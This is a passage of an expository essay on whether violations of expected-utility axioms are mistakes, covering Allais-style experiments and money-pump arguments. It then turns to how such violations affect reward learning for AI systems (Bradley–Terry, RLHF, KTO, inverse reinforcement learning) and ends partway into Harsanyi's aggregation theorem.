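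Their classification is itself biased toward labeling violations intentional. A participant who rejected an axiom at the start, violated it, and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything counts as an intentional violator. To count as having made a mistake, she had to change at least one lottery choice. Inattentive participants therefore inflate the number of intentional violators. This may be why even violations of dominance were classified as intentional about as often as mistaken.

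In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked people hypothetical questions and showed them which of their choices conflicted with the axioms. According to Herweg and colleagues, when people saw the simple and compound versions of the same choice together, they tended to revise their choices towards independence. Seeing the versions together makes the shared part of the lotteries easy to notice and gives no reason to treat the two versions differently.

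People answer different questions in these designs. Most people accept independence when it is stated as a general principle with coloured circles. When they see Allais's lotteries, they can tell that following it may mean giving up a guaranteed fortune, and some decide that this is too much to give up. A person can sincerely endorse a principle before she has thought of the exception. To find out whether she made a mistake, a researcher would have to show her the principle, the case and both arguments together, and check that she had understood them.

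### Similar choices without any risk

Even a person who defends her choices may have got them wrong if the lotteries were too complicated for her. In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea tested this by removing the risk and keeping the complexity. For example, a bag might hold 100 tickets, ten worth $30 and the rest worth nothing. In the lottery, you draw one ticket and receive its value. In the riskless version, you receive the average value of all the tickets, which is $3. A person may reasonably pay more or less than $3 for the lottery, but anybody who values the riskless version at $6 has made a mistake.

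Oprea found that people overvalued and undervalued the riskless bags in much the same way as lotteries. They behaved as if they were weighting probabilities when there were none, and as if they were averse to losses when they couldn't lose. People who showed these patterns most strongly with the bags also tended to show them most strongly with lotteries. He concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated options, and that theories built to fit that behaviour should have little influence on judgements of people's welfare.

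Critics asked whether participants had realised that the riskless bags were riskless. Banki and colleagues reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025 and found that the familiar patterns in the riskless tasks came disproportionately from people who had made errors in the quiz on the instructions. If these people thought they were still playing a lottery, they were applying their ordinary attitude to risk to a task without any, and their answers are not evidence that the attitude itself is a mistake. Oprea replied that the quiz had already corrected such misunderstandings. In his view, the people who made errors were inattentive, and inattentive people take the same shortcuts with and without risk.

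### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, studied this dispute in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and unlimited ability to calculate would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake, since a shortcut may be worth taking for the effort it saves. They also argue that no evidence could show that a person who understood her options and chose what she most wanted should have wanted something else. Researchers can therefore test only whether people failed to understand their options or to pick the best one.

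Participants chose between a gamble to win $30 and a sure amount. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average payout in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so a person who cared only about averages would take the sure amount half the time. Other tasks cut the chances of winning in both options to a fifth of their original values, as in the common-ratio problem. Bernheim and colleagues applied three tests to the results.

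The first test checks whether people understood the options by asking them to fill in a table of the possible payments and their chances. They got 11% of the tables for lotteries wrong. When the tables were right, they took the sure amount 75% of the time and showed a common-ratio effect of 15 percentage points. When the tables were wrong, the figures were 67% and 8 points. Both patterns were stronger when the tables were right, so misunderstanding the odds doesn't explain them. But the test missed about a quarter of the clear errors in riskless tasks, so it may also miss errors with lotteries.

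The second test uses people's confidence in their choices. When they rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, they took the safer option 43% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise. The common-ratio effect was −15 points in the low-confidence choices and 19 points in the others. Taken at face value, these results mean that the people who *don't* show the familiar patterns are making mistakes.

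But people often report low confidence for reasons other than doubting their choice. Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people why they had felt less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the option they had picked was risky. Someone who takes a gamble may feel unsure of winning and still be sure that she was right to take it. People gave a top rating to a reason that implied they might have chosen badly, such as not understanding the options, in only 22% of the risky choices.

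The third test is Oprea's comparison with riskless tasks. Its results at first suggested that the violations are mistakes, as the top row of this table shows. In the riskless tasks, people who always picked the larger payment would score 50% and 0 points.

| Version of the experiment | Took the sure amount: lotteries | Common-ratio effect: lotteries | Took the simpler amount: no risk | "Common-ratio effect": no risk |
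|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all the choices | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Tables before each choice | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 14 points | 60% | 4 points |
| Oprea's format with a reminder that there is no risk | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |

Most of the match disappeared when people had more help noticing that a task was riskless, while their choices between lotteries changed much less. The match had come largely from people mistaking riskless tasks for risky ones. In the second version, people described 12% of the riskless tasks as risky. In those tasks they took the simpler amount 71% of the time and showed a "common-ratio effect" of 23 points, compared with 53% and 4 points in the other riskless tasks.

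These experiments also bear on Oprea's reply to his critics, that quiz errors merely identify inattentive people who take shortcuts everywhere. If that were so, people who made no quiz errors should show weaker patterns with lotteries as well as in the tasks without risk. In the experiment that used Oprea's format, a quarter of participants made no quiz errors. They took the sure amount in 81% of the simple lottery tasks and had a common-ratio effect of 16 points, both slightly higher than the figures for the other participants. In the tasks without risk, their corresponding figures were 49% and 0 points.

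The complexity explanation is therefore weak for these two patterns, although complexity does cause errors. Even with the reminder, people chose the smaller of two certain payments 27% of the time, but those errors mostly didn't resemble caution or a common-ratio effect. Loss aversion could still fit Oprea's account, because Bernheim and colleagues didn't test it. Their results also don't settle the dispute over noise, since random errors can produce a common-ratio effect even in people who understand every option.

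### Making an Allais chooser pay

Another argument is meant to show that violating independence is a mistake whatever people think of it. In the popular version, which the online essay *On The Independence Axiom* sets out, anyone who violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can become a money pump. But the essay also points out that a person who violates independence can still rank all her options consistently, so swaps made before a draw won't lose her money. A trader can exploit her only by offering another swap partway through the draw.

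The woman in Machina's quadratic example chooses A and D in Allais's problem. She starts with C, which pays $1 million if the winning ticket is numbered 1 to 11 and nothing otherwise.

1. The trader offers to swap C for D, which pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, for a fee of $1. She scores D at 0.120 and C at 0.116, so she accepts.
2. An official announces whether the winning ticket is one of numbers 1 to 11. If it isn't, she gets nothing.
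3. If it is, D has become a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The trader offers a certain $1 million in its place for another $1. Looking only at what can still happen, she scores the certain million at 1.500 and the gamble at 1.459, so she accepts again.

| Winning ticket | If she had kept C | After the trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | $1,000,000 | $999,998 |
| 12 to 100 | $0 | −$1 |

She ends up with C minus a dollar or two, whichever ticket wins. The first trade alone isn't a sure loss, because D could pay her $5 million. The loss is certain only because she would give D up at step 3, the only point at which holding it could make a difference. An expected-utility maximiser can't be exploited this way, because the difference in expected utility between C and D is 0.11 times the difference between the certain million and the gamble, so she prefers the corresponding option at both steps.

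The woman can protect herself by looking ahead. If she sees that she will reverse the first trade, she can refuse it and keep C. She then loses no money but ends up with a lottery she likes less than D.

Looking ahead can also cost her money. Suppose she already holds D and knows that the trader will offer to swap it for the certain million at no charge at step 3. She would now pay a dollar to have D made non-exchangeable. But she could have kept D for free by refusing the swap, so she ends up a dollar worse off than necessary in every case. She might also pay the official to say nothing until the final draw. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay to avoid free information that only she will use.

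Real people may be harder to exploit than this woman. In Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game, most people planned to take the certain prize, as they probably would have done once they reached the second stage. Most preferred the riskier option only when the choice was described by its final odds, so a trader would do best to describe the first swap by its final odds.

### Risks already borne

In 1989 Machina objected to step 3 of the exploitation argument, where the woman ignores the 89 losing tickets once the official has ruled them out. Her preferences don't let her value one part of a lottery separately from the rest. She bore an 89% chance of getting nothing, and in Machina's view that risk still matters after she has survived it, much as what you ate for lunch can affect what you want for dinner. So at step 3 she should still compare C with D. She prefers D, so she refuses the second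 trade and loses nothing from the first.

His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it but would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either of them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. The mother answers that Benjamin has had his chance. Most people would side with the mother, even though her answer depends on a possibility that no longer exists.

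It is less clear that the Allais chooser can say the same. Suppose two women must each choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The first reached this choice by surviving an 89% chance of nothing. The second would have received $1 million if any of those 89 tickets had won, as in the choice between A and B. If both have the preferences in Machina's example and follow his advice, the first gambles and the second takes the million, although they now have the same prospects. Each also survived many risks before the raffle, and Machina needs some way to decide which of those still count.

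The philosopher John Broome's work suggests another account of the mother's choices. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". Once we describe the outcomes that way, her choices no longer violate independence. The Allais chooser could likewise say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than winning nothing on a long shot. But if every such difference creates a new outcome, no choice can violate independence, so somebody has to decide which differences are reasonable to care about. For Allais's choices, the question is then whether it is reasonable to care about disappointment.

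The woman could also keep to her plan, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. She may feel drawn to the certain million at step 3, but she refuses it because gambling was part of the plan she judged best. She gets D and pays only for the first swap. By her original ranking, she does better than someone who gives in at step 3 or someone who foresees giving in and keeps C.

The objection is that at step 3 she has nothing more to gain from the plan. She would rather have the million, she can take it, and nobody will be harmed if she does. A defender can reply that people who carry out their plans do better by their own standards in the long run. That is a good reason to become such a person, but it doesn't show that she should refuse the million this time.

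The exploitation argument therefore shows that an Allais chooser loses money if she ignores past risks, fails to look ahead and can't keep to a plan. It doesn't show that wanting a guarantee is a mistake. To avoid this loss, however, she has to give weight to past risks, limit her future choices or sometimes act against what she wants at the time, which an expected-utility maximiser never has to do.

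### The same trap with unknown odds

Ellsberg's three-colour urn allows the same kind of trap. Suppose a woman judges each bet by its worst case and is sure that between 20 and 40 of the 90 balls are black. She holds the bet on red or yellow, whose chance of winning could be as low as 50/90, so she pays $1 to swap it for the bet on black or yellow, whose chance is exactly 60/90.

An official then draws a ball and says whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, her bet wins only if the ball is black, and the other bet wins only if it is red. The worst case for her bet is 20 black balls and 30 red ones, which gives her a 40% chance. The worst case for a bet on red is 40 black balls, which gives a chance of 30/70, or about 43%. So she pays another dollar to switch to red. She ends up with what her original bet would have paid, minus one dollar if the ball is yellow and two if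 it isn't.

In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used reversals like this one, and the refusal of free information they can lead to, to argue that aversion to ambiguity is not a rational response to missing information. They suggested that people in Ellsberg's experiments misapply a habit of avoiding bets on unknown odds. The habit serves them well outside the laboratory, where the person offering such a bet often knows more about the odds than they do.

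The woman has more freedom than Allais's chooser over what to believe at the second step. Nobody disputes that an Allais chooser then has a 10/11 chance of $5 million. With the urn, she has to revise a whole set of possible mixtures, and the example assumed that she kept all of them. Suppose she instead keeps only those with at least 30 black balls, the mixtures under which her plan to bet on black was at least as good as betting on red. Her worst-case chance of winning with black is then 50%, and she keeps her bet.

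Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff showed in 2007 that rules of this kind can make ambiguity-averse people follow their plans. But under such a rule, the woman's beliefs about the urn depend on which bet she had planned to make and on what she would have won if the ball had been yellow. This applies Machina's solution to beliefs, and it is open to the same objection about possibilities that no longer exist.

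Marciano Siniscalchi's reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, "Two out of three ain't bad", defended ambiguity aversion differently. He argued that a person can't always make Ellsberg's choices, follow her plans and ignore what might have happened, but can reasonably give up one of the three. If she foresees that an announcement will make her abandon a good plan, refusing to hear it may be sensible. Klaus Nehring accepted more of the criticism, agreeing that the existing theories had failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. He proposed that people facing unknown odds should look for decisions that hold up under many possible beliefs, instead of avoiding ambiguity for its own sake.

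## Learning a reward function from people who violate the axioms

A decision analyst can show a client where her answers conflict and ask which ones she wants to keep. Engineers who train a machine-learning system on people's choices rarely do this. They use the choices to fit a reward function, a numerical objective that the system learns to maximise. If the choices violate the axioms, the engineers must either model the violations or let them distort the reward function.

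### The Bradley–Terry model

The data are usually pairwise comparisons. A person sees two options, such as two answers to a question or two routes for a robot, and picks the better one. The standard model for such data, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each option a reward r and assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change them.

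To fit the model, engineers choose the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If people pick A over B in 80 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference between their rewards, r(A) − r(B), is log 4, or about 1.39. For language models, a neural network computes r from the text, so the network can also score answers that nobody has compared.

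In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward network and fits the language model directly to the comparisons.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply across comparisons. If people choose A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C twice as often as the reverse, the model implies that they choose A over C six times as often as the reverse. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this restricts RLHF to transitive preferences that a single reward can express. The model can't represent someone whose preferences form a cycle.

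### Comparisons of uncertain outcomes

When the options are lotteries, engineers also need a rule for computing an option's reward from the rewards of its possible outcomes. They usually take the probability-weighted average, which is expected utility, so the method depends directly on the independence axiom.

The randomness in the Bradley–Terry model can hide some violations. Like the random errors Loomes warned about, it can explain why a majority shrinks when the chances of winning are scaled down, but not why the majority switches sides, as it did in Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem.

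Violations of expected utility can distort the reward function that a robot learns from people. Suppose a robot that moves among people learns from a woman who considers a minor collision as bad as 100 minutes of delay, but who weights the probability of a loss by Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, with their parameter of 0.69. She gives a 1% risk a weight of about 4%, so she will accept up to 4 minutes of delay to avoid it. If the robot assumes she maximizes expected utility, it will divide 4 minutes by 1% and infer that she considers a collision as bad as about 400 minutes of delay, which is about four times the true figure.

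This error does no harm as long as every risk is 1%, because the learner's inflated estimate of the cost offsets its failure to overweight the risk as the woman does. But suppose the robot reaches a crowded doorway where it has a 50% risk of a collision. The woman gives this risk a weight of about 45% and would accept a delay of 45 minutes to avoid it, while the learner would accept nearly 200.

The table shows what the learner would infer if all its comparisons involved the same level of risk.

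| Risk of collision | Her weight | Delay she accepts | Inferred cost of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4 minutes | 397 minutes |
| 10% | 17% | 17 minutes | 170 minutes |
| 50% | 45% | 45 minutes | 91 minutes |
| 90% | 77% | 77 minutes | 86 minutes |

If the learner is trained on a mixture of risks, it will fit a compromise that depends on how many comparisons of each kind the engineers included. More data with the same mixture will make the compromise more precise but not correct. Decision analysts have the same problem when a client's utility curve changes with the probabilities used in the questions.

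A learner can avoid the distortion by estimating the woman's probability weights along with her rewards. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, using a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. They simulated each of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, 50 times to find the range of results. The reward depended on five features, including progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians and the number of collisions.

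The users who compared the actions were also simulated. Some maximised expected utility, some followed cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, and others followed prospect theory with stronger distortions. Tung and colleagues trained one learner that assumed expected utility and one that estimated the prospect-theory parameters as well as the rewards. They repeated the training with five random seeds and measured each learner's regret in new scenes. Regret is the value lost by taking the learner's preferred action instead of the user's.

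Each learner had lower regret when its model matched the user. With prospect-theory users, the prospect-theory learner kept improving as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. With expected-utility users, the prospect-theory learner did worse because of its extra parameters.

These results show that the distortion can matter, but the test favoured the prospect-theory learner because the simulated users followed exactly the kind of formula it was trying to fit. Real people may follow neither theory. Bernheim and Sprenger's experiments, for instance, found no sign of the rank-dependent weights that cumulative prospect theory requires. Tung and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary and leave tests with human participants to future work.

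They also measure regret using the user model's valuation of actions, including its probability weights and loss aversion. A learner that correctly inferred how bad the user considers a collision, but chose actions using undistorted probabilities, could still have high regret. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can imitate such users better by modelling their attitude to risk. They assume that a robot should imitate that attitude, which is a separate question.

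Tung and colleagues also combined the 1992 parameters with a different weighting formula, by the economist Drazen Prelec. With a parameter of 0.69, Prelec's formula gives a 1% risk a weight of 5.7% instead of 4%. Their simulated users therefore overweighted rare collisions even more than the woman in the example does.

### Comparisons of finished texts

A person who compares two finished answers from a chatbot sees no lottery, so the independence axiom matters much less, and the wording of the answers and the rater's reference point matter more. Suppose two answers recommend the same programme in the disease problem, but one describes it as saving 200 people and the other as letting 400 die. If raters prefer the first answer, the learned reward function will favour its wording, although the advice is identical.

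The reference point matters most when raters judge one answer at a time. A rater who expects little may approve of a mediocre answer that she would have rejected after reading several good ones. In a pairwise comparison, the other answer is a natural reference point, but that point changes from one pair to the next.

Raters can also overlook differences between answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are almost equally good from those that are hard because the important difference is difficult to notice. For example, a fluent answer with a subtle error might get half of the votes against a correct one. A Bradley–Terry model would then give the two answers equal rewards, just as it would if raters had split evenly because the answers were almost equally good.

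Xing models this by multiplying the difference in reward by a number that represents the rater's attention to that pair. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages over both are hard to notice. If they compare each pair 100 times, the expected results might be these:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
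|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 88 | 128 |
| C | 40 | 12 | – | 52 |

A wins most of its comparisons against each other option, but B wins more comparisons in total. When all pairs appear equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total wins, so it puts B first. Collecting more comparisons would not change this ranking.

Xing tested whether a single score for each model could explain real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from pairs of language models. After excluding ties and pairs with few votes, he had 15,001 votes on 32 models. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, the log odds of each language model beating the next would add up to zero around any cycle, apart from sampling noise. In the real votes, 4.2% of the variation could not be explained by any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% in votes simulated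 from the best-fitting scores. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The misfit is statistically clear but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Pooling votes from different people on different questions could have produced it even if every voter paid attention. The Arena data therefore give a reason to doubt that one score captures everything in the votes, but little reason to expect seriously wrong rankings of those models.

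### Prospect theory in language-model training

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had already applied prospect theory to training language models. Its method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer, which is easier to collect than a comparison between answers.

KTO treats an answer as a gain or a loss according to how training has changed its probability. If the new model gives an answer twice the probability that the original model did, its implied reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The reference point z₀ is the average implied reward of the answers the new model would produce. The value of an answer with implied reward r is

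v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is desirable, and v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable.

Training maximizes the average v, so it raises the probability of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones. The function σ is S-shaped, like the value function in prospect theory, and β controls how quickly it flattens out. Ethayarajh and colleagues used σ because the original power function made training numerically unstable. The constants λ_D and λ_U weight desirable and undesirable answers, respectively.

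The default version of KTO omits two main features of prospect theory, probability weighting and loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues left out probability weighting because people don't see the full range of answers that a language model could give. They also set the weights on desirable and undesirable answers, λ_D and λ_U, to be equal, so the method has no loss aversion unless the user adds it.

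In their experiments with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed DPO. They also changed KTO's design to see which features mattered. They trained one model in several ways, and the table gives the scores for each version on GSM8K (mathematical problems) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
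| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with undesirable answers counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with desirable answers counting double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The reference point and the S-shape both improved the scores, but loss aversion made them worse. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend adjusting the constants so that the desirable answers count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as the undesirable ones. They think this works because most of their tests reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and they say the opposite setting may be better for preventing toxic answers. The best setting therefore depends on the task and doesn't measure how people feel about losses.

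The S-shape may also help for reasons unrelated to psychology. Because the curve is nearly flat at both ends, answers with very high or very low implied rewards have little effect on training. If the model gives a "desirable" answer an extremely low probability, the label may be wrong, and ignoring it is sensible. Ethayarajh and colleagues make this point, and warn that KTO may also ignore difficult but important answers. They add that people almost certainly judge texts differently from how they judge gambles over money.

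KTO's success is therefore good evidence that it is useful for training, but weak evidence that raters follow prospect theory. The gains and losses in its formula are changes in a model's probabilities, which raters never see. Tung and colleagues' learner used prospect theory to separate a user's rewards from her attitude to risk, while KTO uses a similar curve as its training objective.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extended the idea to image-generation models, and *MR-Align* (2025) used KTO to make reasoning models more factual. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) derived a similar objective for controlling continuous movements safely.

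*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) reintroduces probability weighting to explain why training usually works better online, where the model keeps generating new answers for evaluation, than offline, where the collection of answers is fixed. The paper argues that people overestimate the chance of extreme answers and underestimate the chance of typical ones, and that online training comes closer to this perceived distribution. It also proves that clipping, a standard technique that limits how far one training step can change the model, is a special case of sampling answers with such a bias.

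They then modified DPO, KTO and an online method called GRPO to include the bias. The modified methods regularly update the reference model and clip the probability ratio of each token (a word or part of a word), with different limits for increases and decreases. In tests of following instructions, models trained online beat a strong competitor 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained offline. The modified methods closed this gap using the same offline data. Liu and colleagues don't expect this to work with every dataset, because the original model must already assign the answers a fairly high probability.

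Liu and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that people misjudge a language model's probabilities the same way they misjudge the odds of winning money. Frequent updates and clipping may help for purely technical reasons, since engineers introduced clipping to keep training stable. To test the psychological explanation, researchers would have to ask people how likely they think various answers are.

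### Values and biases that fit the same choices

Engineers can also infer a reward function from what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't reveal what people value if we don't know how rational they are. An observer sees only the behaviour, which results from both a reward function and a decision rule that turns rewards into actions. The decision rule includes all of a person's biases.

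The woman who accepts 4 minutes of delay to avoid a 1% risk of a collision is an example. All of these pairs produce the same choices:

| Reward function | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| A collision is as bad as 100 minutes of delay | Use distorted weights, such as 4% for a 1% risk |
| The same, plus a cost for the worry of running a risk, such as 3 minutes for a 1% risk | Maximise the average reward |
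| Collisions and delays are good | Use the distorted weights, and choose the option that scores worst |
| 1 for whatever she actually does, and 0 for anything else | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Do what she actually does, whatever the rewards are |

A system that maximises her reward would behave very differently under each of these pairs. Suppose taking the 1% risk would save 2 minutes. Under the first pair, the system would take it, because the risk is on average only as bad for her as losing 1 minute. Under the second, it would wait, because the risk and the worry together are as bad for her as losing 4 minutes. Under the third, it would cause collisions. Under the fourth, it would do whatever she would have done, and under the last, all actions would earn the same reward.

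Watching the person for longer wouldn't reveal her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with her behaviour under some decision rule. A system that doesn't know which reward function is right also can't rule out a large loss by choosing cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest possible loss.

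Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The third, fourth and fifth pairs look contrived, so we might expect this principle to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The argument then has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a program for a pair can turn it into a program for the person's behaviour by adding a short instruction to apply the decision rule to the rewards.
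2. So the behaviour can't be much more complex than the simplest pair that produces it.
3. Given a program for the behaviour, a few more instructions are enough to write down either of the last two pairs. The fifth, for instance, needs only "reward is always zero" and "behave like this".
4. Those two pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair could be.

The third pair is the first one with two minus signs added. One reverses the rewards, and the other makes the decision rule act on the opposite of whatever rewards it is given. The minus signs take very little code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

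Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the correct pair is more complex than the contrived ones. It must record how strong each bias is in each situation, for instance that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It must also specify which choices count as biased, and people disagree about that. One example the two give is Slovic and Tversky's finding that people have different views of what is rational in Allais's problem.

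They present this last claim as a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, because a language could have a one-character command for the correct pair. But somebody would already need to know the correct pair to design such a language. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the observer still can't use simplicity to choose between the first pair and the third.

### Ways to narrow the possibilities

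People routinely work out what others want and where those others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and propose building a small number of them into learning systems.

In the example of the woman and the robot, a few assumptions rule out several of the pairs. If we assume that collisions are bad, we can rule out the third pair. If we assume that her choices depend on what she wants, we can rule out the fifth. If we also assume that rewards depend only on what happens and not on the choice that led to it, we can rule out the fourth. But that last assumption also rules out the second pair, in which worry is part of what she cares about. Allais thought a reasonable person could value a guarantee for its own sake, and if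 we make this assumption, we reject his view without any evidence about her.

Another approach starts from biases that psychologists have already described. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and overvaluing immediate rewards. Tung and colleagues did something similar with prospect theory. A different method starts from a decision rule that is rational apart from random errors, then adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. This makes fewer assumptions about the form of the biases, but it still assumes people are close to rational.

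Richer data can also help, if the researcher knows how to interpret them. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate rewards, attention and a general tendency to favour one option, and suggests recording how long people take to answer. He analysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 comparisons between tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew exactly how much closer one bar was to the target. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

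In Xing's data, a single choice carried a lot of information about which bar was closer but almost none about how much closer, whereas the response time did carry information about the size of the difference. Response times could therefore help to separate answers that are nearly equal from answers whose difference people haven't noticed. But Xing's data concern eyesight, and a person comparing chatbot answers may decide quickly either because one is clearly better or because she has missed the main fault in the one she chose. Nobody has established in advance which answer is better.

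Researchers could also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. If the woman's answer were reliable, it would distinguish her distorted weights from her worry. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it would be reliable, because people's judgements of their own values and rationality change with details as minor as question order. The experiments on Allais's lotteries support this doubt, since many participants changed their position after reading a single argument.

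### When the model of the chooser is wrong

Each of these approaches can fail if its assumptions are false. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study reward inference with an incorrect model of how people act on their rewards.

Some incorrect models are nearly harmless. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula is right except that a person is twice as consistent as the learner assumes, so her choices follow σ(2[r(A) − r(B)]). The learner will estimate every difference in reward as twice its true size. This doesn't change the ranking of any options, including lotteries, because a utility function's unit is arbitrary. It can still affect RLHF, where engineers weigh the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model. If the rewards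 double and the penalty stays the same, the model will drift further.

Some incorrect models of human choice give the wrong ranking of outcomes. Suppose a man wants to catch an early train but stays in bed too long on 90 days out of 100. The Bradley–Terry model treats his errors as random, so under the model he is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. Fitted to his choices, it therefore assigns a higher reward to missing the train, by log 9, or about 2.2. Another hundred days like these would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate without correcting it. A model that allowed for him overweighting immediate comfort could lead to the opposite conclusion from the same data.

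Even a small error in the assumed decision rule can have a large effect. In the collision example, the learner's assumption about the woman's weight for a 1% risk was wrong by 3 percentage points, and its estimate of how bad she considers a collision was wrong by a factor of four. Correcting for a bias she doesn't have would be just as harmful. If her weights were accurate and she really considered a collision as bad as 400 minutes of delay, a learner that assumed the 1992 weights would make the robot accept far more collisions than she wants.

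### People who are still learning

Most of these methods also assume that a person's decision rule stays the same. But a new subscriber to a film service might try several genres before finding out that she likes thrillers best, so her early choices are a poor guide to her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences from her choices, without seeing the rewards she gets from them.

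They first assume only that she learns well enough for her average loss, compared with always making the best choice, to shrink towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does just by predicting that her latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds hers by at most 1.

An observer can't work out all of a viewer's rewards from her choices, however much data there is. If she watches only thrillers, she may find every other genre worthless, or she may like every genre equally and have no reason to switch. The difference matters to a film service that has run out of thrillers, because other films would satisfy her only in the second case.

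The observer can learn more from someone who keeps making random errors. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second model, she chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is her current estimate of its reward and β measures her consistency. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Her estimates may start out wrong, but they approach the true rewards over time.

In this model the observer can infer differences in reward by counting her choices. Suppose β is 1 and in the long run she picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. Then a thriller's reward exceeds a comedy's by log 2, or 0.69, and a comedy's exceeds a documentary's by log 3, or 1.10. Her early mistakes affect these percentages less as she makes more choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if she learns fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero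 once she has tried every option. The observer must also know β, because the same counts would imply differences half as large if β were 2.

These are theorems about idealised learners, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their second model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. Both models also assume that experience brings a person's choices closer to those that maximise her average reward. That assumption fits someone finding out which films she likes, but may not fit someone who violates independence. Some participants who gave Allais's answers kept them after reading the case against those answers. An observer who waits for such people to correct themselves will misread their later choices too.

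## Combining the preferences of many people

A health agency or a chatbot serves many people who want different things. Even if a planner could learn each person's utility function without error, the planner would still have to combine those functions into one objective.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi showed that expected-utility theory leaves the planner surprisingly little choice. His theorem has three assumptions:

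- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- The planner's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

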